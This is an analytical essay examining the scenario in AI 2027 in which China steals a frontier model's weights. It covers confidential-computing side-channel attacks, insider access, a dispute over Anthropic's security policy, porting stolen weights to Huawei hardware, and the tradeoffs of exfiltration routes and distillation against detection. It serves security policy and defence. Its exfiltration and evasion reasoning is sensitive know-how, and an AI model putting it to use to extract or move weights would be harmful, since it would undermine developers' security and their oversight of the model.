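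Two other attacks, RMPocalypse (ETH Zurich, 2025) and StackWarp (the German research center CISPA, 2026), broke into protected virtual machines on AMD processors. Both required only control of the server's software, which the insider in AI 2027 provides. AMD released fixes for both.

The software attacks make the scene more believable because they show that an administrator can sometimes defeat a protection designed to keep administrators out. They don't show that such an attack would work on OpenBrain's machines. The GB300 racks in the scene use Nvidia's own CPUs, and neither RMPocalypse nor StackWarp was a side channel in the strict sense. The thieves would also need a flaw that Nvidia hadn't fixed by February 2027.

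A state might well have an attack that has never been published. Chinese rules require researchers and companies in the country to report newly found software flaws to the government, and Nevo says the government passes them on to its hackers. Intelligence agencies have also been far ahead of public research in the past. IBM discovered a powerful method of breaking encryption in the mid-1970s and learned that the US National Security Agency already knew about it. Other researchers published the method only in the late 1980s. So the lack of a published attack on a particular Nvidia rack is weak evidence that nobody can break it.

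The rack may be easier to break into than AI 2027 assumes. VentureBeat describes Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, as the first rack to extend confidential computing across the CPUs, the GPUs and the links between the GPUs. OpenBrain's GB300 racks are from the previous generation. If this description is right, at least one of those parts was unprotected in them, and the thieves might have been able to get in through it without a side channel.

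### What the insider adds to a technical attack

An insider and a software flaw are more useful together than separately. An outside hacker has to get into the network, move between machines, gain higher permissions and break the encryption, and may need a separate unpublished flaw for each step. An insider's credentials cover most of those steps, so the thieves in AI 2027 can save their rarest tool for the protected virtual machine, where the credentials don't work.

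Companies usually rely on several layers of defense, so that a failure in one doesn't expose everything. Nevo thinks this works well against an attacker who knows of one or two unpublished flaws, and much less well against a state that knows of 50 or 100. Assuming that the controls in this section fail independently would therefore make OpenBrain look safer than it is.

Nevo advises testing the whole combination. A company can hire a team to try to steal the weights, giving it the credentials that a capable spy would probably get and a few cards that each let the team declare one obstacle broken. These advantages stand in for resources that a state has, so the company can't dismiss a successful theft by saying that real thieves wouldn't have had them.

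### Chips that lack the protection

All of this assumes the weights are on chips that support confidential computing. Elsiejang1 surveyed public documents and found that, of the chips American frontier laboratories use, only Nvidia's GPUs appeared to have the protection built in. AMD's AI chips depended on a protected CPU beside them, an arrangement open to side-channel attacks. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia lacked comparable encryption of on-chip memory.

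This matters because large developers use several kinds of chip. In November 2025, Anthropic was running its models on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs, Trainium and Inferentia. If the same weights are on all of them, a thief can choose the least protected. OpenBrain could keep Agent-2 on protected hardware only, but would then have fewer machines to run it on.

The gap seems to be closing. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page lists the TPU 8tx, a chip for "secure and confidential inference", as coming soon. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy head of security, claims in *The Permanent Defender Advantage has a Single Point of Failure* that confidential computing has advanced on Trainium, TPU and Nvidia hardware, but he gives no details. Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework already included TPUs with this protection in its highest security level, at which people generally shouldn't be able to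 access the weights, even with someone else's approval.

### The dispute over Anthropic's standard

An insider may work for a cloud company rather than the laboratory. Cloud companies own many of the datacenters that run frontier models, and their staff administer the machines. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this arrangement put Anthropic in breach of its own security policy.

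The policy's ASL-3 Security Standard, which Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, is meant to provide strong protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and company employees. It does not cover state programs that specifically target Anthropic. A footnote also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Only "basic" insiders, who have no such access, are in scope. By this wording, an administrator of inference servers is out of scope even if they have no connection to a state.

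Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, examines the promise about corporate espionage. Anthropic sends its weights to ordinary datacenters run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, staff could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by altering access records. Habryka thinks a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. He read the exemption for "insiders" as covering only Anthropic's own people, so it wouldn't apply to a cloud provider's staff.

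Jason Clinton replied that Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, but that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that Habryka's scenario was out of scope because an update on 14 May 2025 had excluded sophisticated insiders. He took "insiders" to include people at partner companies, and he doubted that those companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

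The two then found that they understood the footnote differently. Karnofsky had taken sophisticated insiders to mean people with authorized access to the weights, and he wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to systems rather than weights. On his reading, the policy exempts few people at the cloud companies, so most datacenter staff are back in scope and Anthropic's compliance depends on whether they could get the weights out. Karnofsky guessed that this would be quite difficult, and Habryka guessed that it wouldn't.

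Neither published evidence that would settle this. The physical attacks described above suggest Habryka is right to worry about people who can touch the machines, particularly where the chips lack built-in protection. His case about motive is weaker, since he gave only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year. He also didn't think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless.

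The motive matters less for AI 2027, because a foreign intelligence service could recruit a technician at a cloud provider without any executive's approval. Possible insiders would then include people outside the laboratory's own staff. The ASL-3 standard would not cover such a theft on either reading, because the thief would be a state.

Anthropic has since replaced the policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old one committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*, Hashim reports Karnofsky's 2026 view that stopping states from stealing weights would take "extreme" measures, which no company could adopt in the near term and still develop AI quickly. This view makes it more believable that OpenBrain, which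 is racing to stay ahead of DeepCent, would still be vulnerable to this kind of theft in early 2027.

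## How long it takes to run a stolen model on other hardware

When the last piece of the checkpoint arrives in China, DeepCent does not yet have a working model. AI 2027 says only that the company "scrambles" to get Agent-2 running efficiently. By August 2027, six months after the theft, DeepCent has tested, deployed and further trained the model.

How long it takes to get a stolen model running depends on what counts as running it. The first milestone is answering a single prompt correctly, even if slowly. The second is serving many conversations at once efficiently. The third is running enough copies to speed up DeepCent's research, with enough chips left over for experiments. A thief could reach the first milestone within days and still be months away from the third.

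### Fitting the model into memory

A chip can use weights quickly only if they are in its attached memory. A machine can produce a first answer by loading the model from disk a few layers at a time, but this is far too slow for a service.

Nvidia lists 20 TB of GPU memory for one GB300 NVL72, the type of rack in the scene. Huawei's closest equivalent is the CloudMatrix384, which Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. It links 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks to work as one machine. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists 128 GB of memory per chip, or 49 TB in total. The research firm SemiAnalysis rates each Ascend at about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, but the Huawei system has more than five times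 as many chips as the NVL72.

The weights share this memory with the conversations in progress. For every token in a conversation, the model stores some intermediate results (the KV cache) so that it doesn't have to recompute them. DeepSeek-R1 needs about 70 KB per token. Agent-2 is larger and might need 200 KB, though this is a guess. A research assistant working with a few papers and a lot of code could easily reach 100,000 tokens, which at that rate would take up 20 GB.

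| System | Memory | Share used by 3 TB of weights | Long conversations that still fit | Share used by 8 TB of weights | Long conversations that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 20 TB | 15% | About 850 | 40% | About 600 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 49 TB | 6% | About 2,300 | 16% | About 2,050 |

These numbers depend heavily on the model's design. DeepSeek's models use a method that shrinks the cache by up to 93%. A model without this method could need 15 times as much memory per conversation, and the Nvidia rack would then hold fewer than 60 long conversations alongside 3 TB of weights.

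Either system has more than enough memory for the weights, and a thief could start with much less hardware. Four Huawei servers with eight chips each could hold the 3 TB file and the data for a few conversations. The weights would fit on no fewer than 38 of Nvidia's H800s, older chips with 80 GB of memory each, made for the Chinese market. Any large Chinese AI company has that much hardware.

Huawei's next system may have less memory than the company first announced. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech at a Huawei conference, Xu (2025) promised an Atlas 950 with up to 8,192 chips and 144 GB per chip for the last quarter of 2026. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD* product page lists up to 1,024 chips with 96 GB each. At 96 GB per chip, one cabinet of 64 chips would have 6.1 TB, enough for 3 TB of weights but not for 8 TB.

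### Thousands of copies

AI 2027 measures the AI workforce in copies, meaning separate workers rather than separate files. One set of weights in memory can serve many conversations at once, so running 10,000 copies takes far less than 10,000 times the memory of one.

Published speeds for DeepSeek-R1 allow a rough estimate of the chips that 10,000 copies of Agent-2 would need:

1. Zuo and colleagues got 1,943 tokens per second from each Ascend chip, with every conversation receiving at least 20 tokens per second. That is about one and a half times the 10 words per second that AI 2027 gives for human thinking.
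2. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. If Agent-2 has 6 trillion parameters and uses the same share of them as Kimi K3, it needs about 220 billion per token, six times as many. The speed per chip falls to about 320 tokens per second.
3. Zuo and colleagues tested conversations of about 4,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the chip has to read 20 GB of cache for each new token, which takes about 6 milliseconds at the memory speed that Tom's Hardware reports. This lowers the speed to about 110 tokens per second.
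4. At 20 tokens per second each, 10,000 copies produce 200,000 tokens per second. They need about 1,800 chips, or five CloudMatrix384 systems.

The conversations alone would take up 200 TB, which also requires about five systems. The chips must process new input as well, such as files and experiment results. Doubling the total to allow for that gives ten systems, or 3,840 chips.

According to Xu, Huawei had deployed more than 300 systems of this type by September 2025, with up to 384 chips each, or as many as 115,000 chips in total. Running 10,000 copies of Agent-2 would take about 3% of them. More than 20 customers were using these systems, so DeepCent could not take them all. But the total excludes systems sold since then and all of China's Nvidia chips, and in the scenario, the group that DeepCent leads uses almost half of China's AI computing power. Even if each copy needs five times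 as many chips as estimated, DeepCent could still run thousands of copies.

Matching OpenBrain would be much harder. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human speed. If Agent-3 needed as much computation per token as Agent-2, that would take over 700,000 Ascend chips, more than six times the 2025 count. Even that many chips might not reach 30 times human speed, which is about 400 tokens per second. When Zuo and colleagues required a new token at least every 15 milliseconds, or about 67 per second, the output of each chip fell by almost three quarters.

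Experiments would use even more chips than the copies do. AI 2027 has OpenBrain using 6% of its computing power in June 2027 to run copies of Agent-3 and 25% for experiments. DeepCent's AI researchers would also have to wait for experiments to run, with fewer chips to run them on, so adding more researchers would help less. In the scenario, this shortage is the main reason DeepCent is still working at half OpenBrain's pace in August.

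### What the file lacks

Besides the weights, DeepCent needs several other things to run the model, most of which are small files or pieces of software.

| Missing piece | What it does | How a thief could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture description | Gives the exact order of the calculations, including how the model chooses its experts | Infer much of it from the shapes of the weight tables and test the rest |
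| Tokenizer | Converts text to numbers and back | Steal it, or try one from the company's public models |
| Number format | Explains how to turn the stored bits back into weights | Compare with known formats |
| Serving code | Spreads the model over many chips and groups requests together | Adapt free software or the thief's own |
| Kernels | Carry out the heaviest calculations with low-level programs written for one type of chip | Write new ones for the available chips |

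RAND's Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a thief can't always infer the full architecture from the weights, but he considered the missing pieces "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. He seems right about the resources needed. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, while a small team of good engineers could write most of what is missing. But small mistakes can be hard to find. Putting the layers in the wrong order will produce obvious nonsense, while a slightly wrong constant might leave a model that writes fluently but makes more errors in long calculations.

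The easiest way to catch such mistakes is to compare the copy's answers with the original's. Because OpenBrain has not released Agent-2, DeepCent could not buy the original's answers as it could with a public model. An insider would need to supply some prompts with the original answers, preferably with the probabilities the model gave to each token.

An agent like Agent-2 also needs software that lets it run code, search files and keep notes. Without it, the model might answer questions well but do research poorly. DeepCent has built its own agents and could adapt their tools, though Agent-2 would work best with the tools it was trained with.

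### Moving the model to different chips

The weights are easy to move to other hardware. A script can regroup them for a different number of chips, and any modern AI chip can multiply them. Most of the work is adapting the number formats and the kernels.

DeepSeek publishes its weights in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that the Ascend 910C chip can't process directly. Zuo and colleagues converted the model to INT8, which stores whole numbers and a scale factor. They report that its accuracy on 16 benchmarks was comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service.

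If Agent-2's 3 TB consist of 6 trillion 4-bit weights, DeepCent has a harder conversion to make, because the Ascend 910C doesn't support 4-bit calculations either. Storing the weights at 8 bits would double their size to 6 TB, which still fits easily into a CloudMatrix384. The Atlas 950 supports a 4-bit format called MXFP4, but Nvidia's own 4-bit format, NVFP4, groups and scales the numbers differently.

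On other hardware, a stolen model would first run correctly but slowly. Huawei's adapter for PyTorch, the software most researchers use to write their models, can run many existing programs on Ascend chips with few changes. In PyTorch's default mode, the main processor starts each operation separately, and the AI chip may sit idle between them. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (xDeepServe team, 2025) instead describes compiling the whole calculation in advance for the stage when the model writes its answer, so that the chip can run it in one go.

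The biggest gains come from new kernels. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a chip must send each token to the chips that hold the chosen experts and then collect the results. At Huawei, this took at least a quarter of the time spent on these layers. Zuo and colleagues wrote two kernels that combine the exchange with part of the calculation and let one chip write directly into another's memory. They also convert each token's data to 8-bit values before sending it, which cuts each message from 14 KB to 7.5 KB.

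Much of this tuning applies to one model on one machine. Huawei generated DeepSeek-R1's answers on 160 chips with two processors each, so every processor held one expert. Kimi K3 has 896 experts, more than the 768 processors in a whole CloudMatrix384, so the same layout would not fit. DeepCent would have to find a new layout for Agent-2.

If OpenBrain ran Agent-2 on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, more of the stolen software would be useless. Both have their own compilers and kernels, and DeepCent would have to replace the kernels whether it used Nvidia or Huawei chips. The serving code would still show the architecture, which is the hardest part to guess. Weights stored at 16 bits would probably need little conversion, since all of these chips support a common 16-bit format, but weights in compact formats could need more. A company that uses several kinds of chip, as Anthropic did in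 2025, must have several versions of its serving software. A spy who copied that company's code might get a finished Nvidia version.

In the scene, the weights are stolen from Nvidia racks, and some of China's computing power comes from smuggled or older Nvidia chips. DeepCent could reuse much of OpenBrain's software on those chips, though a kernel tuned for a GB300 may need changes for an older chip.

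The code that Chinese spies have been stealing for years also helps DeepCent prepare before the theft. Once DeepCent knows the architecture, it can fill a model of the same shape with random numbers and use it to write and time the kernels. The model's output would be meaningless, but most of the calculations take the same time whatever the weights are. The balance of work between experts is an exception, because it depends on which experts the real model uses. Chinese leaders begin planning the theft by mid-2026, so DeepCent could have had half a year to prepare. The scramble in AI 2027 makes more sense if DeepCent didn't know about the plan, or if Agent-2's design was too new to be in the stolen code.

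### What open models show

Open-weight releases show that competent engineers can get an unfamiliar model running on the first day with the developer's help, even on Huawei hardware. Kimi K3 was available from seven providers the day it was released. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, its instructions already listed vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for serving models, as well as a 16-bit version for Huawei's Ascend chips.

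Running the model well took longer. DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as V3, appeared in January 2025. Xu says Huawei's research teams then worked until 30 April to ensure its chips could meet customers' needs, and he acknowledges that customers raised many issues with Ascend after DeepSeek's release. In June, Zuo and colleagues reported 1,943 tokens per second per chip, slightly more than the 1,850 that DeepSeek averaged on Nvidia's H800. DeepSeek's figure came from a live service and Huawei's from a controlled test, so the two may not have been equally efficient in practice. But Huawei had clearly reached the second milestone within about five months.

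The xDeepServe team later reported a peak of 2,400 tokens per second per chip, about a quarter more than in June. Its system also serves models from several other Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI's Kimi. Once a company has good kernels for one mixture-of-experts model, it can reuse many of them for the next.

Zuo and colleagues had help that a thief would not get. DeepSeek publishes detailed papers, and Zuo and colleagues call DeepSeek's own deployment a valuable reference for theirs. They also worked with engineers from SiliconFlow, a company that sells access to open models. DeepCent could not ask OpenBrain why a result looked wrong, and secrecy would limit how many people could work on the problem.

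DeepCent has some advantages too. Huawei was improving immature software in 2025, and a thief in 2027 would start from the finished version. A state could also assign more engineers to the work than a company would. The stolen model could even help install itself. AI 2027 rates Agent-2 almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering, which includes writing kernels, so even a slow copy would be useful.

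The following times seem reasonable for a thief who has most of the code. They are guesses based on the open releases, and a very unusual architecture could make all of them longer.

| Milestone | On Nvidia chips | On Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|
| First correct answer | Days | One to three weeks |
| Efficient service | Two to six weeks | Two to five months |

The third milestone could follow within weeks if DeepCent had already reserved the chips. DeepCent would also have to change how its researchers work, and better kernels can't speed that up. AI 2027 allows six months for testing, deployment and further training, which is ample given these times, and a prepared thief could be faster.

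### The cost of delay

A heavily compressed copy would also need retraining before it was useful. Brown and colleagues used 1 billion tokens to retrain their smaller model. Retraining a model of Agent-2's assumed size on that many tokens would take under half an hour on ten CloudMatrix384 systems, if the chips ran at 30% of their top speed. But a larger model may need more repair. If it needed as many tokens per weight as the small model got, retraining would require 4 trillion tokens and take about ten weeks. Nobody has tested which figure is closer, but the thieves in the scene don't need to retrain the model because they take the full file.

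Every stolen model falls behind as its developer improves the original. OpenBrain's daily updates change the weights but usually not the architecture, so the thieves don't have to restart the port. In March, a month after the theft, OpenBrain has Agent-3, which speeds up its research fourfold, and by June the speedup is tenfold.

For DeepCent, the value of the theft depends more on how soon it could have built an equivalent model itself. Agent-2 tripled OpenBrain's pace in January 2027, and DeepCent trailed by about six months, so it might have reached the same level on its own in July. If the port is finished by early April, the stolen model puts DeepCent about three months ahead of where it would otherwise be. If the port takes five months, the advantage is almost gone. The theft is probably worth more than this estimate suggests, since DeepCent works more slowly than OpenBrain and would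 likely need longer than six months to catch up. In 2024, Nevo thought that stolen weights might put a thief years ahead. That is plausible for a country without a strong AI industry, but much less so for one six months behind.

Aging matters less for other uses. Nevo was most worried that someone would use a stolen model to do something terrible, and a newer model elsewhere doesn't prevent that. American officials in AI 2027 are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability, which is only a little below that of the best humans. China would need far fewer chips to use Agent-2 for cyberattacks than to speed up research, and could perhaps start within weeks of the theft. But defenders would also be using OpenBrain's newer models to fix the weaknesses Agent-2 looks for.

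DeepCent can also train the copy further, as it has done by August. This takes much more memory than running the model. *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode*, from the newsletter China Research Collective, reports that Huawei and partners in Shenzhen further trained DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, in June 2026. The training needed about 25.6 TB of memory, or 16 bytes per parameter, and fit on one CloudMatrix384. At that rate, a 6-trillion-parameter Agent-2 would need 96 TB, which would fill almost all the memory of two such systems before they processed any training data.

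## What security specialists dispute about the scene

In the security supplement to AI 2027, Dean draws on two small polls taken at AI security workshops. FAR.Labs, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, held the first workshop on 16 November 2024. Of the 30 participants, 27 responded to three statements.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
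| No AI company will achieve SL5 for its weights unless the law pushes it to and the government helps | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| If AI security became the government's top defense priority, with over $100 billion, a whole frontier project could reach SL5 in under six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

The 27 participants may not represent security professionals as a whole. People who attend a workshop on AI security have usually decided already that the subject is urgent, and Dean doesn't list the participants' jobs or experience. Even if they were a random sample, the share of the profession that agrees with the first statement would probably be anywhere between 59% and 89%. The 78% is the share of participants who agreed, not the chance of a theft, and a participant who put that chance at 55% could agree as readily as one who put it at 95%. Someone who thought a theft 60% likely over the five years to the end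 of 2029 would put the chance at only about 17% a year, assuming constant risk.

Ten participants gave probabilities in the second poll, held over Zoom on 23 January 2025. They gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027, and a 41.5% chance that Stargate, OpenAI's giant datacenter project, or a cluster of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028. If these figures are averages, one person changing an answer from 20% to 80% would move the result by six points, so the decimals mean very little.

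Dean adjusts both figures upward. In his forecast, the government learns of the theft within four weeks, and the leading American project reaches WSL5 around the end of 2027. He reasons that AI advances quickly in the scenario and the government gets involved early. These adjustments are reasonable in a scenario, but they make the forecasts more favorable to the defender than the poll was.

Neither question tests whether the weights could be stolen in two hours. The first prediction would also come true if the theft took a year or the thief walked out with a drive, and the second question assumes that the theft has happened. The second question does bear on how soon the government finds out, and here the main story is more favourable to the defender than the participants' forecast. OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House soon after the transfer, whereas the participants thought the government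 was slightly more likely than not to still be unaware after a month.

Other specialists emphasize the defender's advantages. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS informed by consultations with 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, calls weights "uniquely defensible" assets, partly because their size makes them harder to take out covertly. This is probably the best argument against the scene, because the thief has to move a very large amount of data through a few places that the defender controls and can prepare in advance. The argument is weaker if the thief can choose another route.

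### One theft or several

In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 but never gets the weights of a later model. A reader called this naive in an online discussion. In the story, China has years of infiltration behind it, insiders who know OpenBrain's infrastructure, and a good understanding of how the company's models are built. The reader argued that such a strong attacker should be able to steal weights more than once or twice, and that China could also distill the models by training its own to imitate the answers they give to customers.

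One of the scenario's authors agreed that a second theft was very plausible and said the decision had been close. The scenario has only one theft mainly because OpenBrain and the US government could quickly and cheaply make another harder and slower to prepare, and because China had less to gain, being only two or three months behind for the rest of 2027.

The second reason assumes that "behind" means DeepCent is now where OpenBrain was two and a half months ago. At half of OpenBrain's pace, which is about DeepCent's speed in August, DeepCent would need roughly five months to reach OpenBrain's current position. Under the cap that OpenBrain adopts after the first theft, a transfer takes about three months, and getting the model to run efficiently on Nvidia chips might take another two to six weeks. DeepCent would therefore have the stolen model working only two to six weeks before it could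 have built its own. That is a small gain for a risky operation, so the authors' choice makes sense if the transfer takes three months.

It makes much less sense if the thieves can compress the file. If mild compression cut the transfer to 22 days, the same theft would put DeepCent three or four months ahead.

An early reviewer of AI 2027 raised this problem in the same discussion. The reviewer said the cap on outgoing traffic was the main reason Agent-3 and Agent-4 stayed safe in the story, because it makes a theft take longer and gives American intelligence more chances to notice. In AI 2027, intelligence agencies are confident that they would at least see China preparing for another theft. But the reviewer had since become less optimistic about such caps, because developers seemed to be moving toward smaller models and heavier compression looked more feasible. The reviewer now guessed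 that China would probably steal the full weights again, though a single theft was still plausible.

The reviewer also pointed out that the original objection allows for fewer further thefts than it seems to. OpenBrain has only three main models between the start of 2027 and December, when its security becomes very good, so two thefts would already cover two of the three. Operations that take months can also happen only a few times before the story ends.

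The supplement omits a possibility raised in the discussion, that a thief might steal only what a model learned late in its training. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. A thief with a decent model of its own might need only the results of the second stage, and could get much of that by training its model to imitate the stronger model's output. The reviewer thought this would make a moderate difference to the forecast. The difference could be large if most of a model's value comes from reinforcement learning, but the thief still needs the full weights file if the value comes mainly from the model's size and the first stage.

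The scenario's publisher, AI Futures Project, kept the theft in later work. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China again has spies in the leading American companies and steals Agent-2. This time the theft is "not subtle", which removes the need to explain how 3 TB could leave quickly without anyone noticing.

### Whether the thief needs to hurry

A state that wants Agent-2's abilities has several ways to get at least some of them.

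| Method | What the thief gains | What the thief gives up | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer in hours | A current model, possibly before anyone can respond | Normal-looking traffic | The volume leaving each server and the site |
| Transfer over weeks or months | Traffic that is easier to overlook | An up-to-date model | Any discovery during the whole period |
| Physical drive | No egress limit or network monitor to get past | The safety of working from abroad | Device logs, cameras and searches at the exit |
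| Distillation | No need for the weights or the encryption keys | Some of the model's ability | Unusual accounts or patterns of prompts |
| Algorithmic secrets | Knowledge that can improve every later model | A finished model | Suspicious colleagues, or planted false details that turn up elsewhere |

OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, which creates a problem for a slow transfer that a fast one largely avoids. Pieces taken over a month would come from about 30 different versions and might not work together. The thief would need to store one complete version inside the company's systems while sending it out. Defenders could then look for several terabytes of unexplained storage as well as unusual traffic.

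Whether a faster theft justifies the greater risk of being noticed depends on how quickly the model loses its value. By the estimates in the previous section, a fast theft in February puts DeepCent about three months ahead of where it would be without the model. A 27-day transfer would reduce that gain to about two months, and a 90-day transfer would leave almost nothing. If the defender takes 122 days to find half of all intruders, which is typical for espionage, the 27-day transfer escapes detection 86% of the time, so its average gain is 1.7 months. A fast theft gains more on average if it succeeds more than 57% of the time. If the defender finds half of all intruders within 14 days, that threshold falls to 17%.

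The hurry in AI 2027 is reasonable because DeepCent is close behind and OpenBrain has no automatic block. A thief who wanted the model for hacking, or whose own AI industry was years behind, would lose much less by waiting and should prefer a slower theft unless the laboratory is good at finding intruders.

A thief can fill a physical drive about as fast as one server in the scene sends data, and the drive fits in a pocket. The thief still needs the encryption keys or an unencrypted copy of the weights. The larger drawback is that someone has to be in the building and can be caught there, whereas a hacker in another country usually can't be caught. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists several physical routes among the threats to AI systems, from planted devices to armed break-ins. It also lists less secure copies of sensitive data. These may be the easiest target, and a laboratory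 gains little from protecting its inference servers well if a researcher has such a copy elsewhere.

Distillation would get around a cap designed to protect the weights. A billion tokens of answers take up about 2 GB, less than a thousandth of the size of Agent-2's file, and would take less than half an hour to send under OpenBrain's later cap. Even 100 billion tokens would take less than two days. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a customer could buy a billion tokens for $10,000 and 100 billion for $1 million. The best defense is to monitor what each customer requests and show customers as little of the model's reasoning as possible.

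In February 2027, though, Agent-2 has no customers, so China can't distill it through a public service. An insider could collect its answers, but only through an employee's account. The objection is much stronger for Agent-3-mini, which OpenBrain releases in July. Distillation also requires a good model to start from and enough chips to train it, and the copy learns only the abilities that appear in the answers it sees. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), lists distillation from reasoning models among the techniques that helped the Chinese company DeepSeek compete with leading American models on an order of magnitude less computing power. That shows the technique is useful to a company short of chips, but not how much of a frontier model's research ability an outsider could copy.

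Algorithmic secrets are the hardest target to protect. At around 1 KB a month, they are too small for any limit on outgoing traffic to stop. Dean thought in 2025 that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important ones. Participants in RAND's study noted that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

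According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight can improve several generations of the thief's own models, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. An insight can stay valuable for years or for only a few weeks before someone else discovers it or a better method replaces it.

By their figures, better algorithms have been cutting the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about two thirds a year, so six months of progress is worth about 1.7 times as much computing power. If China stole every insight that put OpenBrain six months ahead, its 12% of the world's AI computing power would be as useful as about 20%. That is a large gain from a few kilobytes of text, but Agent-2 itself triples the speed of research. A state would want both the insights and the model's weights,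 and China steals both in AI 2027.

### Whether anyone can build state-proof security

Specialists also disagree about whether a laboratory could defend itself against a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo, who led that study, later wrote that the United States would still be years away from such protection even if its security depended on it tomorrow. He argued that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state.

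His remedy is a government program lasting two or three years. It would begin with small pilot datacenters that run finished models but don't do the first stage of training. Full-scale facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Government teams would attack the systems every three months, using insider credentials and unpublished software flaws.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic. It presents a design for SL5 datacenters that companies or governments could build today with proven technology. The design splits the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Engineers would also prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as intended.

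The two positions differ less than they seem to. The new design protects already-trained models and requires fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that these constraints make it unsuitable for general use. OpenBrain retrains Agent-2 daily and uses it to run experiments, so the company would have to change how it works before moving the model into such a building.

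The SL5 Task Force is working on a broader solution, which it hopes to make available to American laboratories by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people take part, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, chip suppliers and datacenter operators, which makes it more likely that laboratories could use the solution. But the group promises only an option, so laboratories may not be secure by that date. Even if the group met its target, the protection would come at least a year after the theft in AI 2027.

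Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of security. In another online discussion, one participant defined state-proof security as an 80 to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights over two years. Dean asks for a 95% chance that an attempt would fail over two months. If a state made 12 separate two-month attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, a company would have only a 54% chance of keeping its weights for the full two years. To reach 80 to 90%, it would have to limit each attempt to about a 1 to 2% chance of success. Real attempts are not independent, because both sides learn from each one, but the two-year definition is still much stricter.

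A former security practitioner replied that nobody could achieve the two-year version for a file in daily use. The practitioner thought that even the measures in RAND's 2024 report would not be enough, and that the report left out several standard espionage techniques. This is one person's judgment, without a worked example, but it points to a real weakness, since any security standard can cover only the attacks its writers thought of.

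### What laboratories would accept

The same practitioner doubted that any laboratory would adopt RAND's measures, because either the network isolation or the demands on suppliers would be unacceptable on its own. The practitioner had often told organizations what their chosen level of security required, and they had refused and installed something far weaker that they treated as equivalent. By this account, a laboratory described as "SL5" in 2029 might not have the protection that level requires.

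In RAND's later study of algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar divide among the 20 specialists they consulted. Those who wanted strong measures mostly accepted that these would be very costly, and those who stressed the costs mostly accepted that security required them. The two groups disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption in a particular organization.

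The specialists also disagreed about physical protection, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against the signals that equipment gives off. Some traditional cybersecurity experts doubted it was necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered it essential against a state. The intelligence side has a good case, since its members are more likely to know what such operations involve. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that current datacenter standards rarely call for enough shielding outside classified sites, so a laboratory that followed them could miss this threat altogether.

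Nevo argues that companies are unlikely to pay for strong security on their own, because they would suffer only a small part of the harm from a theft and those that spent heavily on security would fall behind rivals that didn't. Anthropic (2026) made a similar argument about itself when it replaced its safety policy in February 2026. It cited RAND's judgment on SL5 and said that the strongest measures in the old policy might be impossible without collective action. Williams and Freund also justify the change by arguing that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that its models had reached a higher level of capability, since reaching it would have triggered very expensive protections or even a pause.

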